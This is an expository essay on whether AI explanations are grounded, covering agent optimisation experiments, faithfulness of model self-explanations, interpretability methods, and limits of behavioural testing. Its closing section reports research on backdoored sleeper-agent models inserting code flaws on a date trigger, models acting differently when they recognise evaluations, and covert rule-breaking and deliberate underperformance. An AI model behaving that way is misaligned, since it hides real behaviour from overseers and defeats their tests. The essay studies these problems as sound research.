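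The other task was to tune a small neural network, with about 530,000 adjustable numbers, that sorts photographs into ten classes. The model could choose from 24 changes to the training settings, such as larger or smaller learning steps. Here it had direct information about training, including the network's errors and the size of its gradients, which determine how much each number changes at each step. The network's accuracy started at 78.6 per cent and reached 82.4 per cent at best.

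Chacón Sartori calculated two scores. The action success rate measures how often the chosen change improved the result. The abductive success rate measures how often the measurements matched the hypothesis. (Abduction is reasoning from an effect to its likely cause.)

| Task | Successful actions | Hypotheses that matched the measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up programs | 72% | 41% |
| Tuning the network | 60% | 90% |

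The model often did the right thing for the wrong reason when working on the programs, whereas it usually diagnosed the network's problem correctly but often failed to fix it. Chacón Sartori attributes the reversal to what the model could observe. He suggests that when the measurements revealed little, the model fell back on programmers' rules of thumb from its training data, which often work for reasons it cannot check. More revealing measurements let it recognise the problem, but that was not enough to identify which of the 24 changes would help. He predicts intermediate results for tasks in between, such as speeding up database queries.

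### The miss rate that did not move

One of the ten programs, jacobi-2d, repeatedly replaces each number in a grid with an average of itself and its neighbours. The model's hypothesis was that vectorising would reduce cache misses and so make the program faster:

vectorising → fewer cache misses → faster program

The best version ran 1.27 per cent faster than the original, but the miss rate stayed between 22.17 and 22.18 per cent in all ten rounds. Chacón Sartori thinks the real cause of the speedup was probably better fetching of data in advance or more instructions running at the same time, but he measured neither.

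The model had correctly predicted that the program would run faster, so its explanation would count as grounded if judged only by that result. Chacón Sartori calls it ungrounded because the model named the miss rate as the mediator, and the miss rate did not change. His score is therefore a partial test of mechanism, although he presents it as a measure of functional grounding. The operator who believed that the dial opened a gas valve would fail the same test if somebody attached a gas meter.

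Failing this test is more informative than passing it. If the miss rate didn't change, a lower miss rate can't have made the program faster. If the rate had fallen, the explanation could still have been wrong, because vectorising might have reduced misses and increased speed independently, as in the fork where X affects both M and Y. Chacón Sartori accepts that a hypothesis can pass by coincidence when measurements tend to move together, and that a correct hypothesis can fail if the measurement is too coarse. The miss rate, for instance, is misses divided by requests for data. Vectorised code usually makes fewer requests, so the number of misses could fall while the rate stayed the same.

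His main example from the tuning task raises a different problem. In the third round, the model's hypothesis was that switching to a simpler training method had made training unstable. The hypothesis passed because the gradients had grown sharply and the errors had become more erratic. The model then capped the size of the gradients, a common remedy, but the network's loss (a measure of error) on images kept out of training rose from 0.77 to 1.17.

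The hypothesis was about something that had already happened, and the model's measurements already showed signs of it. The switch was itself an intervention, so some causal evidence supported the diagnosis. But Chacón Sartori's standard concerns what the *recommended* interventions will do, and the one recommended in this round was followed by a worse result. If he scored other rounds in the same way, the 90 per cent partly measures how well the model described readings it already had.

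### How strong is the evidence?

The results come from two tasks, one small network and models from late 2025. Chacón Sartori accepts that the results show only that the two scores can diverge in opposite directions, not how often they do. He argues that this is enough, because a single counterexample refutes the claim that coherent explanations are always grounded. But people who rely on such explanations need only believe that they are usually grounded, so it matters how often the scores diverge.

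The tasks also differed in ways other than what the model could observe. The tuning task had twice as many possible changes, and programmers have been writing advice about compilers for decades. Chacón Sartori replies that if tuning were simply harder, both scores should have been lower, but one was much higher. That reply does not rule out that some problems, like many diseases, are easy to diagnose but hard to fix, regardless of what anyone can observe.

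The percentages are hard to interpret because he doesn't say what chance would produce. Suppose each hypothesis implies only that some measurement will rise or fall. If the measurement always changes, a coin toss will be right about half the time, which is better than 41 per cent, but if it often stays flat, as the miss rate did for jacobi-2d, a coin toss will be right less often. In the tuning task, several signs of instability tend to appear together, so a vague hypothesis about instability has several chances to match. The 72 per cent is also hard to interpret, because it depends on how many of the 12 changes would have helped anyway.

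The study also seems to have had few independent cases. The difference between the two tasks is 61 percentage points (31 in one direction plus 30 in the other), with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 33 to 91. Chacón Sartori ran the programs more than 4,000 times, but he does not say how many times he repeated the tuning task. A single run of ten rounds would give scores of 60 and 90 per cent if six actions and nine hypotheses succeeded.

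An appendix makes it harder to accept that 72 per cent of actions succeeded on the programs. It tests how many earlier rounds the model should see. On average, 33.3 per cent of actions succeeded when the model saw five earlier rounds and 20.0 per cent when it saw ten, and he does not explain why both figures are so far below 72 per cent. If only a third of actions succeeded while 41 per cent of hypotheses still matched, the model would have been right about causes more often than it acted successfully, which is the opposite of his finding. He infers from the test that language models do not learn from long feedback, but the results for single programs were erratic, with success falling from 50 per cent to zero on one and rising from zero to 40 per cent on another.

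He also did not measure coherence, although his argument is about explanations that are coherent but ungrounded. He treats coherence as constant because the model had to set out its reasoning in a fixed format. But a model can fill in a hypothesis and an action without the action following from the hypothesis. The experiments do provide one fairly clear case, jacobi-2d, in which a sensible explanation predicted the outcome but was apparently wrong about the cause.

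### Acting because of an explanation

For Chacón Sartori, understanding also requires that an agent act because of its explanation. He compares an agent that doesn't to a student who gives the right answer while ignoring the teacher's sound explanation. He thinks the experiments show that language models don't meet this requirement, since they succeeded with wrong explanations in one task and failed with right ones in the other.

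Neither of his main examples shows this, because both are compatible with a model that always acts on its explanations. A doctor can correctly diagnose a bacterial infection, prescribe an antibiotic because of the diagnosis, and fail because the bacteria are resistant. The model may have failed in the same way when it capped the gradients because they had grown too large. An agent can also act on a false explanation and succeed by luck. The model may have vectorised jacobi-2d because it expected fewer cache misses.

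The average scores can't settle the matter either. If 72 per cent of actions and 41 per cent of hypotheses succeeded, both could have succeeded together in anything from 13 to 41 per cent of rounds:

| Rounds in which both succeeded | Actions that worked when the hypothesis was right | Actions that worked when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 32% | 100% |
| 41% | 100% | 53% |

If the top row were true, the model would have done better with wrong hypotheses than with right ones. The bottom row would be more encouraging, but it would not show that the hypotheses led to the actions, because the same rule of thumb might have produced both.

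A direct test is to change the explanation and see whether the action changes. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) proposes a version of this for models that explain their predictions. Researchers would remove the step that the explanation presents as decisive and check that the model's confidence drops in proportion. They would also supply that step alone and check that the prediction stays roughly the same. With jacobi-2d, an experimenter could replace the hypothesis about cache misses with one about wrongly guessed branches. If the model still chose to vectorise, the stated reason probably had little effect on the choice.

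Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic ran tests of this type in 2023. They cut short the reasoning that models wrote before answering, or inserted mistakes into it. This often changed the answer in some tasks but rarely in others. Researchers can therefore measure whether a model acts on its stated reasons, which seems to vary by task.

The requirement is also unclear. Chacón Sartori holds that a master craftsman who "just knows" where to strike the chisel, but cannot explain it, meets the requirement without having a coherent or grounded explanation. But if meeting it means acting because of an explanation, the craftsman fails, having no explanation to act on. If acting on experience is enough, a language model that applies rules of thumb from its training might also qualify. The requirement is more plausible as a condition on understanding than on grounding. We may doubt that people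 understand an explanation that never affects what they do, but whether vectorising reduces cache misses does not depend on anyone's reasons for vectorising.

### Predicting a model from its own explanation

When a language model is asked why it gave an answer, the opaque system it has to explain is itself. People are also unreliable about their own reasons. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings and most often chose the pair on the far right. When asked why, they did not mention position. Chacón Sartori suggests that language models may do something similar when they give plausible reasons unconnected to what produced their output.

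Researchers call a self-explanation faithful if it correctly describes how the model reached its answer. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) explains that faithfulness can't be assumed, because a model that explains an earlier answer does so in a separate computation, which need not use whatever determined that answer. The model could instead construct a plausible explanation from the answer alone.

Because faithfulness is hard to observe, many researchers test counterfactual simulatability, which is how well an explanation lets a reader predict the model's answers to changed versions of a question. The general idea is older, but *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) first applied it to free-form explanations. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can too. In one real case, GPT-4 answered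 that it would be hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because Morocco is mostly Muslim and people there rarely eat pork. But when the researchers asked whether it would be hard to find pork belly there, it answered no, so its explanation was reasonable but a misleading guide to its other answers.

Chen and colleagues measured how often readers predicted correctly, leaving out questions for which the explanation implied no answer. On yes-or-no questions that required several facts, readers were right about 77 per cent of the time for GPT-3.5 and between 81 and 84 per cent for GPT-4. How plausible people found an explanation had almost no correlation (about 0.01) with how accurately readers predicted from it. Training models to give explanations that people like may therefore not make those explanations more informative about the models.

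A reader might have predicted just as well without the explanation, however. To allow for this, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used the measure

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If a reader is right 80 per cent of the time without explanations and 86 per cent with them, the gain is 6 out of a possible 20 percentage points, or 30 per cent. The test covered 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, such as two patients whose records differed in one or two features, with five language models as readers. Every model's explanations helped on average, with gains from 11 to 37 per cent. The average gain was 43 per cent for questions about diabetes and 6 per cent for moral dilemmas.

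Between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations led all five readers to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The principle can't have been its whole reason, since it would have favoured going straight on in both cases. Random variation can also cause wrong predictions, because a model may not always give the same answer to the same question. But Mayne and colleagues' estimates suggest that this explains only part of the shortfall. For one model, explanations gave a gain of 36 per cent, while a reader who always knew the model's most likely answer could have reached an estimated gain of 78 per cent.

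Human readers seem to gain much less. In Hong and Roth's *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers. With explanations, their accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The study was small, and the gain in accuracy could be due to chance. Language models that acted as readers improved by about 15 to 30 percentage points in the wider study, so their success is a poor guide to what people learn.

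*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) also warns that these artificial readers can bypass the explanations, so they may not use them at all. It cites a 2025 study by Marvin Limpijankit and colleagues, who extended the test from yes-or-no questions to longer pieces of writing and found that explanations helped more with tasks that depend on skill than with those that depend on knowledge.

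### Why a correct prediction does not reveal the process

If self-explanations helped readers because they described a model's processing, another model's explanation should be much less useful. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. A model's own explanations produced an average gain of 30 to 36 per cent, depending on the family, and the replacements produced 28 to 33 per cent. Hong and Roth's later study, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), had a similar result for questions about short passages of text. Reasoning written by a Llama 3 model improved predictions of that model's answers by 24.0 percentage points and of other models' answers by an average of 18.2.

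The other model has no access to the processing it is supposed to explain, so most of the gain must come from elsewhere, perhaps from information about the task or from criteria that many models share. Mayne and colleagues take the remaining advantage, about 2 to 4 percentage points, as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. That inference is reasonable, but a model's explanations could also match its later answers because the same tendencies shape both, even if the explanations don't describe anything that happened inside the model.

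Even perfect predictions would not establish how the model reached its answer. Suppose a model classifies a patient as having heart disease and explains that it compared the patient's age with a threshold of 60. Readers predict that the model will change its answer for anyone younger, and it always does. This is good evidence that age affects the answer, so that part of the explanation is functionally grounded. But the model might have matched the patient to similar cases in its training data, most of them over 60, without comparing the age with a threshold. The comparison is a claimed mediator, and changing the patient's age cannot test it if both processes give the same answers.

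*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tests self-explanations without a reader. The model proposes an edit to the input that would reverse its answer, and the researchers try the edit. The proposal is a definite claim about an intervention, so it can be shown to be wrong. But it too is a claim about which inputs matter, so an edit that works does not show how the model used them.

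An explanation may also predict well while leaving out an important influence. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues showed models example questions with the options reordered so that the correct answer was always A. The models became more likely to choose A, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that such explanations may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, since a short text cannot list everything that influenced an answer. That is a fair defence of a summary, but the possibility of omitted influences makes successful prediction less reassuring. Readers can discover that the pattern matters only if they see a case where it and the stated reasons point to different answers.

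The omission also doesn't show what the model did when it wrote the explanation. *What Would Falsify It?* points out that the model may not have used the pattern then, or may have used it without mentioning it. The text could be identical in both cases, so researchers have to examine the model's internal activations, not more transcripts, to tell them apart.

How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. A hospital that only needs to predict a model's answers for patients like those already tested can use explanations that have predicted such answers well, however the explanations were produced. An auditor who suspects that a model is concealing a reason cannot rely on past predictive success, because the model could give an explanation that fits every case the auditor is likely to try. Mayne and colleagues tested only situations in which models had no clear incentive to misreport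 their reasons, and they leave open whether their results would hold where models have one.

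## Does looking inside the system settle which mechanism is at work?

An auditor who suspects that a language model is concealing a reason could look inside the model instead of asking it to explain itself. Its developers can read and change every number it computes, but this access does not guarantee that they understand the model. Jonas and Kording (2017) showed that complete access to a system can fall short of understanding in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, which applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a computer chip whose workings engineers know in full.

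### Removing transistors one at a time

The chip was the MOS 6502, which ran the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Enthusiasts had photographed it through a microscope and reconstructed the connections between its 3,510 transistors accurately enough for a simulated chip to run the original video games. Jonas and Kording could therefore record the voltage on every wire and remove any part without disturbing the others, which neuroscientists can rarely do with a brain. They treated three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as if they were an animal's behaviours.

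Neuroscientists often study a brain region by checking what an animal can no longer do without it. Jonas and Kording removed transistors one at a time and checked whether the chip could still start each game. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing some of the others stopped only one game, so a researcher might conclude that the chip contains a "Donkey Kong transistor".

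The claim that Donkey Kong will not start without a particular transistor has functional grounding. It is true, and removing the transistor is a precise way to test it. But no transistor specialises in Donkey Kong. Each belongs to some simple circuit, such as one that adds two digits, and a game may or may not depend on that circuit while it starts. The result is therefore little help in predicting which transistors a fourth game would need.

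Engineers understand the chip at several levels. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and fetches the next. If the instruction is to add two numbers, the decoder connects the registers that hold them to an arithmetic unit. That unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Someone who knows all this can work out what a transistor contributes to any game the chip runs.

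The other methods did little better. Some transistors switched on at rates that closely tracked the brightness of the latest pixel, although none of them directly controlled brightness. A statistical method for detecting influence, which checks whether activity in one area helps predict later activity in another, found some real connections. But in Pitfall it missed that the accumulator, which holds the results of the chip's arithmetic, influenced the other stores.

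Jonas and Kording accept that a brain is not a processor, and they recorded only the first moments of each game. They think the removals would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation, such as addition. They also think the right hypothesis about the chip's structure would have been fairly easy to test, but their methods did not produce one, though they produced many true statements about the chip.

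### Matching a network to an algorithm

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what algorithms a neural network has learned by studying its internal activity. Developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023, *Causal Abstraction*) point out that we already know all the low-level causal facts about a network, because we know every number in it and every operation on those numbers. But we lack a simpler description that a person can follow, like the engineer's description of the chip in terms of adders and stores.

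Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simpler description of a network is faithful to it. We match each variable in a proposed algorithm to some part of the network. The algorithm is faithful if intervening on a variable always leads to the same result as the corresponding intervention on the matching part.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* illustrates the idea with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* describes a hypothesis about how such a network might do it:

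S₁ = x + y

w = z

S₂ = S₁ + w

Checking the totals can't test this hypothesis, because a network that added y and z first would give the same totals. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) uses an interchange intervention instead. Researchers run the network on one input and save the activity of the part they matched to S₁. Then they run it on another input, replace that part's activity with what they saved, and let the network finish.

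Suppose they take the activity from a run on 4, 6 and 9 and put it into a run on 1, 2 and 3. In the algorithm, S₁ changes from 3 to 10 while w is still 3, so the total becomes 13. The network should therefore also give 13, which is the wrong answer to both sums. Other results would suggest that the part holds something else:

| What the replaced part holds | Network's answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the answer | 6 |
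| The first number | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| The sum of the first two | 10 + 3 = 13 |
| The sum of the first and third | 13 + 2 = 15 |
| The sum of the last two | 1 + 15 = 16 |
| The total | 19 |

Researchers repeat this with many pairs of inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of cases in which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm.

An answer of 6 would also be informative. Researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that reads some quantity from a network's activity. A probe might read x + y from a part that has no effect on the answer, just as M in the fork could be read but had no effect on Y. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) imagine throwing block letters into a pond. A sophisticated enough device might identify the word from the ripples, but that would not show that the pond represents the word.

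An answer of 13 doesn't show whether the part holds 10 or holds 4 and 6 separately for the network to add later. Researchers can distinguish these possibilities by looking for smaller parts that each hold one of the numbers. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) applies this approach to GPT-2 small, an early language model, after training it to add three numbers from 1 to 10. It compares five hypotheses at each layer: that the model has added none of the numbers, one of the three possible pairs, or all three. Comparing the layers can show how far the calculation has got at each one.

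A variable can be spread across neurons that also carry other variables. Suppose one neuron holds S₁ + w and another holds S₁ − w. For the input 1, 2, 3, their values are 6 and 0, and S₁ is half their sum. To change S₁ from 3 to 10, researchers translate the two values into S₁ and w, make the change, and translate back to get 13 and 7. In a real network nobody knows the right translation in advance, so a method called distributed alignment search trains one to make the network's answers match the algorithm's. The more freedom researchers allow the translation, the easier it is to get a match.

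### Many explanations of one small network

If this kind of test could identify a network's mechanism, only one explanation should pass. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough for a computer to list the possible explanations. Their main example is a network with two inner layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are many ways to compute XOR from simpler logical steps. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check separately for each of the two cases in which only one input is 1.

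The researchers listed every sub-network, or circuit, ran each one on its own, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for every consistent way of interpreting the neurons in each of these circuits as logical steps, and found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or about 45,500 in all.

A single neuron can have more than one interpretation because its activity is a number, and somebody has to decide which numbers count as 1. Suppose a neuron responds to the four possible inputs like this:

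| Inputs | Activity | 1 if above 0.3 | 1 if above 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1.2 | 1 | 1 |

With the lower threshold, the neuron detects whether at least one input is 1. With the higher one, it detects whether both are.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that matched its variables. They tried only two algorithms on this network and found 159 matches that scored perfectly on interchange interventions. Both algorithms had perfect matches, although the two algorithms involve different steps.

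Some of these numbers are weaker evidence against mechanistic interpretability than others. Running a circuit alone shows that it could compute XOR without the other neurons, but not that the whole network relies on it. XOR is also an unusually simple task, with only four possible inputs. When the researchers trained networks to compute several logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell as they added functions, until they reached four. A network that has to compute more with the same neurons may have fewer possible interpretations.

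Larger networks, however, had far more explanations. As the researchers widened the inner layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700. They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone. They accept that large language models might differ, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in those models has to show why.

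### When the translation does the work

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a more general result about the translation between a network's activity and an algorithm's variables. If the translation can be as complicated as we like, then any algorithm for a task will match any network that performs it. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as strings of text can.
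- Every layer keeps all the information about the input.
- At every layer, some pattern of activity would produce each possible answer.
- The network has enough neurons and layers to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network gives the right answers.

The second assumption makes this result possible. If a layer's activity identifies the input, a sufficiently complicated translation can recover the input, carry out the algorithm itself, and then pick whatever activity makes the network give the algorithm's answer. The match is perfect because the translation has done the calculation. If a network discards information, that loss can rule out some algorithms. For example, if one neuron holds only x + y and another only z, nobody can recover x + z from them, because the first neuron holds 3 whether x is 1 and y is 2 or x is 2 and y is 1.

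To test whether this happens in practice, the researchers used sentences in which two people find something and one gives it to the other. The model has to name the recipient. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi is the giver, the answer is Juana. The proposed algorithm uses one inner variable to record whether the giver was mentioned first or second, and then picks the other person.

They looked for this algorithm in several Pythia language models, which ranged from 31 million to 410 million parameters. With complicated translations, they reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 per cent in untrained models, whose parameters were still random. These models could not do the task, so they can't have been using the algorithm. The researchers also found good matches in the two smallest trained models, which never learned the task.

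Linear translations, which only add up multiples of the neurons' activities, gave more plausible results. In the largest model they came close to a perfect match only after full training, and their accuracy improved roughly in step with the model's own. Sutter and colleagues say they cannot justify inferring from this that the model encodes the information linearly, though they are tempted to. Other researchers have found evidence that networks encode some concepts in ways that a linear translation would miss. Researchers who allow only linear translations could therefore overlook real mechanisms, but if they allow any translation, they can find mechanisms that do not exist.

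Even with a linear translation, more than one description of a network can pass. Suppose the adding network has one neuron for x + y, another for z, and an output that adds the two. It seems natural to say that the network computes the total only at the output. But a linear translation can also treat the sum of the two neurons as a variable, T, and keep z fixed. In the run on 1, 2 and 3, replacing T = 6 with T = 19 changes the first neuron from 3 to 16, and the output becomes 16 + 3 = 19. We would expect the same result if the network had already computed the total before the output, so both descriptions pass.

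Testing the match on new material may be a better safeguard. When Sutter and colleagues trained a complicated translation on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, it failed. It had memorised facts about particular names instead of finding a variable the model uses for all of them. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring that an explanation account for the whole network and that researchers show the parts it leaves out make no difference. They doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would be enough, because simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments.

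Researchers who look inside a network therefore still rely on interventional predictions, though about smaller parts. This gives some support to Chacón Sartori's view that functional grounding is the only kind we can assess. But his standard concerned predictions about observable outcomes, and predictions about internal parts can refute explanations that observable outcomes cannot. If replacing the supposed x + y gives 16 instead of 13, that explanation is wrong, even if the network has never made a mistake in addition. As with the cache-miss rate, passing the test is weaker evidence for an explanation than failing is against it, especially if the researchers could adjust the translation until the explanation passed.

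### Is it worth finding the mechanism?

Kästner and Crook think society needs mechanistic explanations of AI systems whose mistakes could do serious harm. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (2024), they argue that researchers should study these systems as biologists study organisms, by working out what the parts do and how they work together. In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, Rabiza (2024) proposes a similar approach, based on the new mechanists' account of explanation. Researchers would divide a task such as recognising a face into smaller jobs, find the parts of the network that do them, and reassemble the parts into a model of the whole.

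One of Kästner and Crook's examples is CLIP, an image model from OpenAI. CLIP would classify an apple as a phone if someone stuck a paper label reading "phone" on it. A saliency map could show that the label had affected the result, but not why it mattered so much. Researchers who examined the network found neurons that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain. Kästner and Crook say that ordinary reliability tests would not have predicted the mistake, and that a model can receive too many different inputs for anyone to test them all.

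The example is good evidence that studying a mechanism can suggest where a system will fail, but weaker evidence that behavioural tests cannot find such failures. Sticking a label on an apple is a behavioural test, and an inventive tester might have tried it. Knowing about the neurons gives testers a reason to try it, just as knowing about the liver enzyme gave researchers a reason to measure it in a new country.

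Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, object to relying on a track record alone. They compare a network treated as a black box to an oracle. An oracle's past accuracy may give us grounds to believe its prophecy, but those grounds have nothing to do with the prophecy's content. They distinguish *behavioural faithfulness*, which requires only that an explanation produce the same outputs as the model, from *explanatory faithfulness*, which requires its intermediate steps to match the model's activity at each layer. In their view, each network contains one ideal explanation of its own behaviour, and the aim of interpretability is to extract it.

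This view may not directly conflict with the results on non-uniqueness. A network carries out one particular sequence of calculations, so its mechanism is a matter of fact, whatever anyone can discover about it. Méloux and colleagues counted simplified descriptions of that sequence. But people need a simplified description, and to check one step by step they have to decide how to translate the network's activity into steps, a choice Sutter and colleagues found very hard to justify. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also rely on a conjecture, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, that people can understand the algorithms networks use to handle new cases. They accept that the project would be hopeless if this were false.

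In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues warned that replacing activity inside a network can switch on a pathway that the network does not normally use. The output then changes as predicted, even though the explanation misdescribes how the network works. According to Méloux and colleagues, one reply from defenders of the method was that the explanation is still useful if it lets people predict and control the network. That reply is reasonable if the goal is to change a model's output, but not if it is to learn why the model gave that output without intervention.

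Google DeepMind's interpretability team now judges its work by practical results. Many researchers had hoped to understand language models with sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into many separate features. In March 2025 the team reported that these features were less useful than simple probes for detecting harmful intent in users' requests, and gave the method lower priority. Later that year it announced that it was moving away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It would instead start from problems that matter for safety, measure progress on tasks with checkable results, and try the simplest method first.

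This approach applies the functional standard to methods that look inside the model. A probe for harmful intent succeeds if it detects harmful requests, whether or not anyone knows what else the model does with the information. Checkable results protect well against the false matches found in untrained models. But researchers can only check a method on problems whose answers they know, and the most worrying cases may be different. Barez and colleagues write that it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods can deal with the failures that behavioural methods miss.

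One argument for relying on behavioural tests alone is that a system helps or harms people through what it does. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that medicine already works this way. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and he thought they should likewise judge a diagnostic system by carefully testing its accuracy. Behavioural tests also work on any model, even one whose developer keeps the internal numbers secret, and nobody has to choose a translation.

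Critics reply that a model can pass a test without having the ability the test is supposed to measure. Millière and Buckner discuss a study in which GPT-3 did about as well as nine-year-old children on stories about people with false beliefs. When another researcher made small changes to the stories, it did much worse. Millière and Buckner conclude that researchers need to study how models process information as well as how they behave. But better behavioural tests exposed this problem by showing that the first tests were too narrow, and a defender of behavioural testing can respond by making the tests more varied.

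### When behavioural tests stop predicting

More varied tests will not help if the model behaves differently because it is being tested. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic built models to behave well only under certain conditions. One wrote safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023, but inserted security flaws when they gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. Anyone who tested the model only with the year 2023 would have found nothing wrong, however many programs they asked it to write.

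Other researchers at Anthropic looked inside the models and reported that simple probes could detect almost perfectly when one was about to misbehave. The researchers did not need to know the mechanism, which supports the practical approach. But Hubinger's group had deliberately trained these models to misbehave, and the behaviour may be harder to detect in a model that acquired it in some other way.

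A model does not need to know the date to behave differently in a test if it can recognise tests from other clues, such as an unrealistic story. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. Suppose that a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of tasks when it takes the situation to be real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises a proportion r of the tests, the testers will observe

observed rate = (1 − r) × 10%

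A model might misbehave in 10 per cent of cases but never in tests it recognises. If it recognises half of the tests, evaluators will see it misbehave in 5 per cent of them. If further training makes it recognise 90 per cent, they will see it misbehave in only 1 per cent. The measured rate falls fivefold, but the model behaves just as badly as before in real use.

In 2025 Bronson Schoen and colleagues from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found signs of this problem. They measured how often models took covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. They then trained the models to consider written principles against deception before acting. In OpenAI's o3, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent across a wide range of tests unlike those used in training.

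But during this training the model also came to recognise evaluations more often, judging by the reasoning it wrote before acting. Ordinary training to improve the model's abilities had a similar effect. When the researchers altered the written reasoning, covert actions became rarer if it described the situation as a test and more common if it did not. The researchers therefore could not rule out that the model's growing ability to recognise tests had caused part of the improvement.

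The result undermines the inference from good behaviour in tests to good behaviour in use. It doesn't mean that the training failed, since the reduction was very large and the researchers do not claim that evaluation awareness explains all of it. The problem resembles that of X and Z always moving together, because even a test made to look more realistic is still a test. Testers can observe what the model would do in real use only by using it for real.

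Researchers can try to change whether the model treats the situation as a test. Schoen's group did this through the written reasoning, which is convenient but misses any recognition that the model does not write down. In the same year, Anthropic researchers tried a more direct method on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which often wrote that it seemed to be in a test. They suppressed patterns of internal activity associated with recognising tests, and the model then misbehaved more often in some tests.

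Changing only the input could not have provided this evidence, because no rewording of a test guarantees that the model will treat it as real. But the interpretation depends on what else the suppressed patterns do. If they also help the model detect harmful requests, suppressing them could make it behave worse for reasons unrelated to tests.
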